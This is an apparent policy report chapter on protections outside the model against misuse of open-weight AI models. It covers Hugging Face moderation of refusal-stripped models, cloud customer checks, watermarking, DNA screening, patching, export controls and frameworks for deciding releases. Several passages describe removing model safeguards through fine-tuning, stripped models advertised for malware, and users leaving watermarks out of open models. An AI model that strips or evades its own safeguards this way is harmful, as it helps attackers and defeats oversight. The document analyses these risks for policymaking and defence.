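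These rules don't clearly cover a model that has only had its refusals removed. It will write malware on request, but its maker may have intended it for fiction or security research. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, Transformer, 2026) examined how the company handles such cases. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had been stripped of its refusals and that the uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. In November, the same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that other people had advertised for attacks also remained, including one whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

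If a platform uses the advertised purpose to decide what stays, it is moderating descriptions more than capabilities. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that doing so only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but he thought offering the result to everyone was different. Woodward's argument fits the evidence on naive attackers better than the developer's does.

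The record on sexual images is worse. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) studied Hugging Face's Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderating what they produced. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools made a fake nude in response to a basic request. Hugging Face has less excuse here than with downloads, because a Space runs on computers that the platform can control, so a filter would work there much as it does for a closed model.

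Deleted models also reappear elsewhere. After changing its policy in May 2025, Civitai, another platform, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Users had already moved thousands of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Private copies are even harder to remove. Some technology bloggers responded to the Nvidia purchase by urging people to save their favourite models while they could, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*.

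Both the US and the UK prohibit sharing non-consensual sexual images. As of June 2026, neither had a ban in force on distributing the tools that make them, although the UK had passed one, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. AI Forensics expected an EU ban on "nudifier" systems to apply from 2 December 2026, subject to final approval by member states. In July, a French official referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and French authorities, and a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask what review the company had carried out before such tools went public. These measures all concern sexual images, and removing a language model that has been stripped of its safeguards and writes malware still depends mainly on the platform's own policy.

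Hugging Face also scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. This protects downloaders against viruses hidden in the files, but it doesn't protect the people a downloader might attack with the model.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Most people who want to run or retrain one of the largest open models have to rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider could verify the customer's identity, refuse suspicious customers and keep records for the police, as banks do under "know your customer" rules.

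The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The proposal had not become a final rule by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). A draft bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), again proposed customer checks, focusing on foreign entities that train models in American data centres.

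The measure now in force is an interim rule of November 2026 on chip exports. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will support a data centre that gives large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, added up across linked data centres. Data centres that already supply such companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to get a licence.

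Total Processing Performance combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Renting that many for 30 days at $6 an hour each would cost about $3.3 million. By comparison, the longest published attack on a filtered model used two processors for 17 hours, and the suggested set-up for Kimi K3 starts at 64 chips. The threshold counts everything a data centre supplies to the listed companies, so the rule can cover a small Chinese customer of a busy provider, but it doesn't cover a criminal in Ohio or London.

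Customer checks by compute providers would do little against naive attackers, who can run smaller models at home. They could slow informed attackers who need a large model, if enough providers took part. But an attacker can use a false identity, rent through a reseller or choose a provider in another country. Providers also can't easily recognise attempts to remove a model's refusals, because the process looks much like the ordinary fine-tuning thousands of customers do. No published study measures how many misuse attempts such checks prevent. Their clearest benefit may be the records they leave for investigators.

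### Tracing models and their outputs

Tracing means working out which released model a copy came from, or which model produced a piece of text or an image. It helps only once someone has shared a copy or carried out an attack. Platforms could use it to find stripped models under new names, and investigators could use it to connect separate crimes. Casper and colleagues list it among five kinds of technical safeguard for open models, and warn that when a model has been modified and redistributed many times, it is hard to establish who is accountable for harm.

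The simplest way to detect a copied model is to compare its file's digital fingerprint with the original's. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so this catches only exact copies. A better method compares the weights themselves, since a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. Distillation defeats both methods, because the new model may share none of the old one's weights.

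To trace text, a developer can add a statistical watermark. One common design works like this:

1. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible words into two equal lists.
2. It slightly raises the chance of choosing a word from the first list.
3. A detector with the same key counts how many words in a finished text came from that list.

In an ordinary 200-word text, about 100 words would come from the favoured list, with a standard deviation of about 7. A reader would not notice if a text had 140, but the excess would be more than five standard deviations, and the odds of that happening by chance are below one in 10 million.

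Watermarking works well for a closed service. With an open model, the user runs the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out. A developer can train the watermark's word preferences into the weights, but further training may then erode them. China has required services to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar requirement, but someone running a private copy to commit a crime has no reason to comply. Tracing mostly catches careless people, so it may slow naive attackers but will rarely hinder anyone else.

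### Screening DNA orders and controlling materials

Companies that make DNA to order can stop a biological attack after it has been planned but before laboratory work begins. Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If the sequence matches one, a specialist asks the customer what it is for, then approves or refuses the order.

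The legal basis for screening has been weak. Leading companies began screening voluntarily. In 2024 a US government framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order instructed officials to revise or replace it. The UK's 2024 guidance was voluntary.

Tests have found serious gaps in DNA synthesis screening. In a 2023 exercise approved by the FBI, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 DNA providers filled them. The researchers were experts, so the result is stronger evidence of risk from informed attackers than from beginners. AI also creates new gaps. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins and other dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions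 most likely to work.

Screening probably works best against an untrained person with no laboratory and no plausible reason to order a pathogen's genes. It does less against the radicalised graduate researcher in Zhang's example, whose university address would satisfy a basic customer check. A provider also can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. A state can make its own DNA or already has the pathogen.

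Controls on other materials work similarly. Many countries license work with dangerous pathogens, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in the chemicals most useful for weapons. The EU bars most members of the public from buying certain ingredients for explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. These rules have gaps too. In July 2023 Congress let the main US security programme for high-risk chemical sites lapse. Aum Shinrikyo bought much of what it needed for sarin through companies it owned, so an informed group with money and patience can get past checks that would stop a lone buyer.

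### Finding and fixing software flaws

Many cyberattacks depend on a flaw that the victim could have fixed. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 72% chance of getting at least one working exploit. But once a user has installed an effective fix for the flaw, none of those exploits should work, whether the attacker is naive or informed.

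The same models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code for bugs with a GLM model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer can't run most protections outside the model, but it can pay for scans like this and give maintainers the results early.

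After someone finds a flaw, maintainers must confirm it, write a fix and release it, and then millions of users must install it. Attackers can also use the published fix to locate the flaw. Suppose 10,000 machines have a flaw and each day a tenth of the remaining owners install the fix. About 2,300 machines are still exposed if attackers take 14 days after the release to write an exploit, and 8,100 if AI cuts that to two days. Finding the flaw sooner would not help those owners unless they also installed the fix sooner.

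Software companies do most of this work, with support from government agencies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026. In the US, the cybersecurity agency CISA tells federal civilian agencies which known flaws to fix and by when. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the Trump administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut CISA's funding.

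Patching fails where nobody maintains the software or where stopping a machine to update it is expensive, as in hospitals and factories. It also can't fix flaws that defenders don't know about, the kind a state is most likely to hoard. Backups and separate networks limit the damage in those cases. Neither helps much when the attacker tricks an employee into handing over a password and then copies the files.

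### Policing abuse material and fraud

An offender can make an illegal image alone on a private computer, so the police usually get their first chance to detect it when the offender shares or stores it online. Platforms compare uploads with fingerprints of known abuse images, remove matches and report them. This works against old material, but a newly generated image has no entry in the database until somebody finds it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Classifiers can flag new images, but they make more mistakes than fingerprint matching, and reviewers must check the results.

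The law is stronger here than for most protections outside the model. Distributing child abuse material is a crime almost everywhere. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal limits how far an image spreads, but the victim has already suffered some of the harm by then. Most of these checks don't reach encrypted and private channels. Policing slows offenders without stopping them, and those who understand these channels will go longer without being caught than beginners will.

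Defenders have a better opportunity to stop fraud, because a criminal earns nothing from a persuasive message until the victim pays. Banks can delay an unusual transfer, check that the recipient's name matches the account and freeze money that hasn't been moved on. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to reimburse most victims of authorised payment scams, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment. These protections apply whether the message was written by a criminal or by a model with its safeguards removed.

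These checks work poorly for cryptocurrency, payments abroad and very large numbers of small thefts. It is also hard to tell how much of the problem comes from AI. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI in scams, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Without a count of AI-assisted cases, police can't easily show that their response is reducing them.

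### Public health preparedness

Epidemic preparedness is the last protection, taking effect after an attacker has released a pathogen. Hospitals and laboratories detect the outbreak, health agencies trace and isolate cases, and companies develop tests, treatments and vaccines. These measures apply regardless of the attacker's class or the source of the pathogen, so a government preparing for a natural pandemic is also doing much of the preparation needed for a deliberate one.

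Even partial measures can make a large difference because infections multiply. If each case infects R others, the number of new cases after n rounds of infection is roughly:

**cases = Rⁿ**

With an R of 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round. If masks, better ventilation and isolation halve transmission, R falls to 1.5 and the tenth round has about 58 new cases. The outbreak still grows, but health agencies have far more time to respond. To shrink it, they would have to cut transmission by more than two-thirds from its original level. The formula ignores immunity and changes in behaviour, so it is useful only for the early weeks.

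COVID-19 is evidence both for and against relying on public health defenses. Companies produced effective vaccines in under a year, but millions of people still died. A deliberate attack could also start in several places at once, which would defeat a plan based on containing the first cluster. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left its rules on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits for later negotiation. Most preparedness work depends on national budgets, which tend to shrink when no epidemic is under way.

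This layer doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model, since it begins to work only after people are ill. It does nothing against most chemical attacks, which don't spread from person to person. For those attacks, the equivalent protection is emergency medicine, with antidotes and staff who recognise the symptoms.

### Measures against states

A state can defeat any weight-space defence and bypass most commercial checks. The remaining options are to learn what it is doing, deter it from attacking, restrict its resources or persuade it to accept limits.

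Intelligence agencies look for signs such as purchases, construction and the movement of specialists. AI companies' own security analyses are another source of evidence, and Bengio and colleagues note that they have found state-associated groups using AI in cyber operations. A group that ran an open model itself would not show up in those analyses.

The threat of retaliation can deter a government from attacking, but this depends partly on whether the victim could identify the attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would bring a government 10 units of benefit and retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. The government has reason to hold back if it thinks the chance of being identified and punished is above 10%. If many groups use the same open model and leave similar traces, that chance could fall from 30% to 8%, which is too low to deter the attack. Deterrence is more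 plausible against a large attack on a power grid than against spying, which states rarely punish with force.

Export controls aim to limit attackers' computing resources. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but until recently it didn't treat renting out those chips through the cloud as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change that, but the Senate had not passed it as of November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The interim rule addresses the problem through chip sellers. It replaces an earlier worldwide licensing scheme and covers service to companies from 22 countries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand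 also need a licence unless the customer qualifies for an exemption, because US officials see a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted.

Export controls have had mixed results so far. NDTV Profit reports that the US government has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, helped supply restricted chips to China. Four years of controls didn't prevent Chinese companies from producing the best open models. The controls may have delayed those models or reduced their number, but we can't observe what would have happened without them.

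Chip controls can restrict how many copies of a model a state runs or how large a successor it trains, but they can't recover weights that have been released. They will barely hinder a weapons programme that needs only one copy running on a few dozen chips.

Agreements between states have had the most varied results. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, under international inspection, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a member. Governments have also agreed voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace, which carry no penalties of their own. Treaties work best when members can check each other's compliance, which is much harder with software than with chemical plants.

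### Which layers affect which attackers

In the table below, "slowed" includes attacks that cost more, take longer or do less harm. Each rating is a judgement about a layer where it operates today, and covers only the kinds of harm that layer addresses.

| Layer | Step it interrupts | Naive attacker | Informed attacker | State-level adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform moderation | Getting a stripped model | Slowed | Untouched | Untouched |
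| Cloud customer checks | Running or retraining a large model | Untouched | Slowed | Untouched |
| Model tracing | Sharing a copy or avoiding detection | Slowed | Untouched | Untouched |
| DNA synthesis screening | Getting genetic material | Stopped by providers that screen well | Slowed | Untouched |
| Controls on other materials | Getting chemicals, pathogens or equipment | Slowed | Slowed | Untouched |
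| Patching | Breaking into a computer | Stopped where the flaw is known and fixed | Slowed | Slowed |
| Policing of abuse material and fraud | Sharing images or collecting money | Slowed | Slowed | Untouched |
| Public health preparedness | Spread of a disease | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |
| Intelligence and deterrence | Planning or deciding on an attack | Untouched | Slowed | Slowed |
| Chip export controls | Training and running models at scale | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed |
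| Agreements between states | Building a weapons programme | Untouched | Untouched | Slowed |

No layer of protection stops a state-level adversary. Two layers can stop a naive attacker outright, and they act on something physical or on the victim's computer rather than on the model.

### A novice seeking a pathogen

An attacker with no biological training, less than $1,000 and several months to make a dangerous virus can find another model stripped of its safeguards if Hugging Face removes one. They can run a modest model at home, where no cloud provider can observe what they do. Their first serious obstacle is ordering DNA without an institution or a credible purpose.

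As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of attackers could get the material they need despite screening, and that a model raises their chance of completing the laboratory work from 1% to 3%. The model would add two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without screening, but only 0.2 points with it. Protections outside the model can therefore reduce the risk from every new model, including those whose safeguards have failed.

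The same calculation is less reassuring when the attacker is the graduate researcher. If a university account raises the chance of getting the material to 60%, the two-point uplift falls only to 1.2 points. Colleagues who notice unusual work or missing supplies would then be a more important safeguard than the DNA company. If both safeguards failed, the public's safety would depend on how quickly health agencies detected the first infections.

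### A criminal group seeking software flaws

The criminal group Zhang describes has five members, a week and between $50,000 and $1 million. Suppose they want to break into small companies and demand a ransom. They download a stripped version of a large open model and rent 64 chips. At $6 an hour per chip, the week costs about $65,000, which they can afford unless their budget is near the bottom of that range. A strict provider might reject their identity documents, but they can try another. The new American rule doesn't apply to them unless they work for a company from one of the listed countries.

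Patching is the protection most likely to stop the ransomware group. The group has little subject knowledge and will probably start with known flaws, which an updated system no longer has. But small companies often update late, and the group needs to find only a few that haven't updated. If it gets in, good backups could let the victim refuse to pay for the return of its data. If another victim does pay, police and cryptocurrency exchanges may be able to freeze the ransom.

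A better-funded group like Conti could use the model to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. Vendors can't patch these flaws until somebody reports them, so the outcome depends on whether defenders have already searched the same code. Defenders can use the model too, but they have to fix every serious flaw they find because attackers need only one that works.

### Layers that fail together

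Two layers give much more protection than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a cloud provider and a DNA company each wrongly accept 20% of attackers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, but if both accept the same forged documents, close to 20% do. A real employee with bad intentions could pass both checks without forging anything. Comparing the DNA sequence with a list of dangerous ones still adds protection, because it doesn't depend on who the customer claims to be.

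Platform moderation and model tracing work mainly when people share copies on sites that cooperate, so neither covers a private copy on a home computer. Tracing, like deterrence, is also less effective when investigators can't connect an attack to whoever carried it out.

Defenders can create shared weaknesses themselves. If every maintainer scans code with the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and an attacker with a different model may find them. A second scan with an unrelated tool is likely to catch more than a repeat of the first. Patching and public health also depend on government budgets, so one round of cuts can weaken both.

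## Deciding whether and how to release

A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, so it has to assess the risks beforehand. For each class of attacker, it needs to know whether they have the resources to recover a dangerous capability, whether that capability would help them much more than models they can already download, and whether anything outside the model would stop them. If attackers can recover the capability, would gain a lot from it and face no other serious obstacle, the developer has a strong reason to withhold the weights.

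The developer must also decide how much danger is too much. Current proposals differ mainly in what they measure the model against.

### A lower threshold for open models

Z.ai wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework's central rule is that developers should assess a closed model as customers will use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, and an open model by what a well-resourced actor, comparable to a developer's own team, could extract through fine-tuning.

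Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 60 or higher on some test. A closed model that is capable of 70 might still pass because its safeguards block most of the questions, so it scores only 20 when deployed. An open model fails if it scores 45 on release but 62 after fine-tuning. If the developer expects tampering to add 17 points, an open model reaches the threshold if it scores 43 on release. The framework recommends a further margin because more people will use the open model, in more settings and without monitoring.

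The framework also considers society's resilience, or its ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could be acceptable later if DNA synthesis companies screened their orders better. This is sensible, but published weights reach every country at once, so the developer has to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

The result puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish a green model in full. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, because the identity checks and filters that would make it tolerable as a closed model can't be enforced once the weights are public. The developer suspends the release of a red model.

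One could object that the rule blocks too much, because a team with a developer's resources could make almost any strong model dangerous and might be able to train its own anyway. This objection has some force for states, but a professional team can also share its modified copy with everyone else. The rule could also block too little. The framework leaves the size of the safety margin to a "holistic judgment" and says nobody has yet set thresholds specific to open models, so a company that wants to publish can choose a small margin. The rule is a step in the right direction, but it constrains developers only if they write down a number before testing.

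### Marginal risk

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used marginal risk to decide whether to release the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It ran its own tests, fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests, and gave four outside organisations early access. The fine-tuned copies gave no new help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and the company published the weights.

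The company also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. A comparison of test scores could miss this effect. However, the company describes training the copies only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling result is therefore weaker evidence about a well-funded attacker than about one who only removes the refusals.

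Judging releases by marginal risk allows too much risk when each release becomes the baseline for the next, because small increases accumulate. The framework recommends reviewing the cumulative trend. A developer could also compare every new model with the best one available on a fixed date. If the limit were ten points above that fixed baseline and each release added eight, the second release would fail because it would be sixteen points above it.

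The approach can also block too much, because a developer slightly ahead of the others has the largest gap to justify, even if a rival will publish a similar model in a month. The developer must then decide whether to include closed models in the baseline. Including one whose safeguards work would make a dangerous release look harmless.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making a model only as open as its demonstrated safety justifies. Most models would stay open. If a model is above the danger threshold but still useful to science, the developer would give access only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank does with its medical data. Other users might work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run the model without receiving its weights.

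Access controls could exclude many of those who gain most from openness, such as small hospitals without research departments. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

Tiers also bind only the developers who adopt them. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high CBRN risk. DeepSeek's open R1 was free to download, though Özcan and colleagues say it scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks didn't measure CBRN risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous in biology, but no common standard required anyone to test for that.

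The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American labs antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. This would reward labs for participating, but the promised schedule might pressure the evaluators.

A developer can combine these approaches, using tiers as a middle course when a model fails an absolute or a marginal limit.

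### From no release to a public download

The options below run from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Option | What the developer can still undo | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | What its own staff and auditors find |
| Hosted access | It can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model | What people try to misuse and which jailbreaks work |
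| Vetted access | It can end access, but only if it has kept the weights on its own machines | What outside experts find when they tamper with the model |
| Delayed release | It can cancel until the publication date | Whether defenders can act on early warnings |
| Full release | It can only remove its own download page | What appears in public copies and incident reports |

Hosted access can include fine-tuning, which reveals more about what the model could become than a chat service does and gives customers much of the flexibility they want from open weights.

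Months without observed attacks on a hosted service are weak evidence that releasing the weights would be safe. An informed attacker who expects the weights to be released has good reason to wait, because the provider could see an attack made through the hosted service. Hosted access is better at revealing careless misuse and flaws that ordinary users run into.

Vetted access is much harder to reverse if researchers receive the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A developer who needs to be able to withdraw a model should let researchers examine it on computers the developer controls.

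Delaying a release is most useful when defenders can finish some of their work before the delay ends. Z.ai postponed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios, and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models and have set no date for opening them to everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

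A two-week delay is short even for software. Z.ai had documented 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 open-source projects. If maintainers had fixed none of them before the delay began, they would have needed to fix 174 a day to finish in time. Biology has nothing comparable to patch, so the same delay would achieve almost nothing there unless the developer used it for more testing.

Each stage also needs a stop condition, because without one it only delays the release. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should halt the release, though it plans to publish stop conditions.

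Withdrawing a public download still does some good. Beginners find fewer copies, commercial hosts have a reason to stop serving the model, and fewer new products build on it. Withdrawal probably works better for very large models, because a model with 700 billion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and few people will keep a spare copy that large. But modified versions stay online under other names, and an informed attacker will probably find one, so the developer should also tell DNA companies, software maintainers or health agencies exactly what it has discovered so that they can prepare.

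### The dispute over restricting open weights

The dispute became prominent in July 2026, after Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had considered measures including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic responded three days later, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August.

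Besides arguing for equipping defenders, the signatories argue that depending on a few closed models is risky because those models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to real and demonstrated harms.

Amodei, replying for Anthropic, agreed with much of this. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather restrict chip sales to China, act against industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The testing would have to be global to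 work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it would benefit too.

Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include companies that sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Neither side wants a ban, but they disagree about who has to prove what, and when. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for the most capable open models, because by then the weights are permanently available. The rule is reasonable for products that their makers can recall.

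The claim that openness favours defenders is stronger in some fields than in others. A software maintainer can use a model to find a flaw and fix it the same day. Amodei fears that in biology a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. No experiment has settled this, but the difference in speed is a good reason to set a stricter release threshold for biology than for hacking.

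National restrictions would also leave foreign models available. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report's finding that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren found the report vague about specific security risks and favoured its proposal to build up American alternatives. If the United States restricted only American releases, many of these users would keep the models they have.

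### What American and European rules require

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can voluntarily let the government examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

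The framework applies only to closed models and doesn't restrict anyone's use of open ones after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though the White House has not published the details. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open models. Even if they did, a foreign lab could decline to take part. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

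In September six companies signed a separate White House accord, also voluntary, that commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. The signatories, which include Meta and Nvidia, both publishers of open models, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

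California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outsiders played in them (Goodwin, 2025). Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law excludes risks from information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source, which is a narrow version of the marginal-risk argument.

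The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model to document it, summarise its training data and comply with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, regulators have been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026).

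Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties if they use a free licence, charge nothing and publish the model's architecture, weights and usage information. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that models with systemic risk don't qualify. The most capable open models therefore face largely the same duties as closed ones, although incident reporting is harder for a developer that can't see how people use its model.

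Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider. According to Steptoe, the usual sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so this test would almost never classify someone who uploads a model with its refusals removed as a provider.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has trained a 700-billion-parameter model with strong biology skills. It filtered documents on dangerous viruses out of the training data and taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Before testing, it decided to withhold the weights if the best tampered copy either outscored experts at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols or beat the best tampered public model by more than ten points. Each score has a margin of error of about five points.

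The company, its model and its test results are invented. The recovery cost is the cost formula's rough projection for a filtered model of this size.

| | Naive attacker | Informed attacker | State-level adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | One untrained person with under $1,000 and six months | A biologist and an engineer with $50,000 and six months | A weapons programme with its own scientists and computing |
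| Access to the withheld capability | Only through someone else's copy | Can recover it for about $12,600 | Can recover it easily |
| Test result | With a tampered copy, beginners finish 7% of harmless stand-in projects, against 6% with the best public model | Tampered copy 48%, experts 40%, best public model 33% | No realistic test; specialists expect somewhat faster planning |
| Remaining obstacles | DNA screening and lack of laboratory skill | DNA screening, which a university account may satisfy | Deterrence and treaties |
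| Verdict | Tolerable | Withhold | Uncertain gain |

The informed attackers can easily afford to run the model. Renting 64 chips at $6 an hour each costs $384 an hour, so after recovering the capability they could still pay for about 97 hours of use. A naive attacker's $1,000 would buy less than three hours, and the beginners gained little in the test. That could change if an informed attacker offered cheap access to a copy with the capability restored.

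The tampered copy beat the experts by eight points, more than the margin of error, so the company withholds the weights. Its 15-point lead over the public model also exceeds the second limit, though less clearly because both scores are uncertain. A good result against naive attackers can't offset this, since the informed pair could do serious harm alone.

The company offers hosted access with biology filters instead and lets vetted researchers tamper with the model on the company's machines. It will review the decision in six months.

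The law would have allowed a full release. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. If the invented model used every parameter for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and below California's threshold. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters in total, is one example, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). If the invented model used only 40 billion parameters per token, its total would be 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds, and it could be just as good at biology.

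If a rival publishes a model whose tampered copy scores 47%, the company's lead shrinks from 15 points to one. A developer that considered only marginal risk would then release. The company's own rule would still prevent release, because the tampered copy of its model outscores the experts.

Once a rival has released a similar model, withholding one's own protects the public much less, because attackers can download the rival's, while honest users lose as much as before. Attackers could use a second strong model to check the first one's answers, but this adds little to the danger the rival has already created. The better reason to withhold the model is that a company's limit isn't absolute if the company abandons it whenever a competitor crosses it. Whether keeping the limit justifies the loss to honest users depends on whether other developers are likely to show the same restraint.

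The decision would, however, change if better filtering cut the score of the company's tampered copy from 48% to 32% while the public model still scored 33%. The company's model would then pass both limits, and the company could publish it. Because the decision depends so heavily on the tampered copy's score, the company should pay an outside team to try to raise it before publishing.
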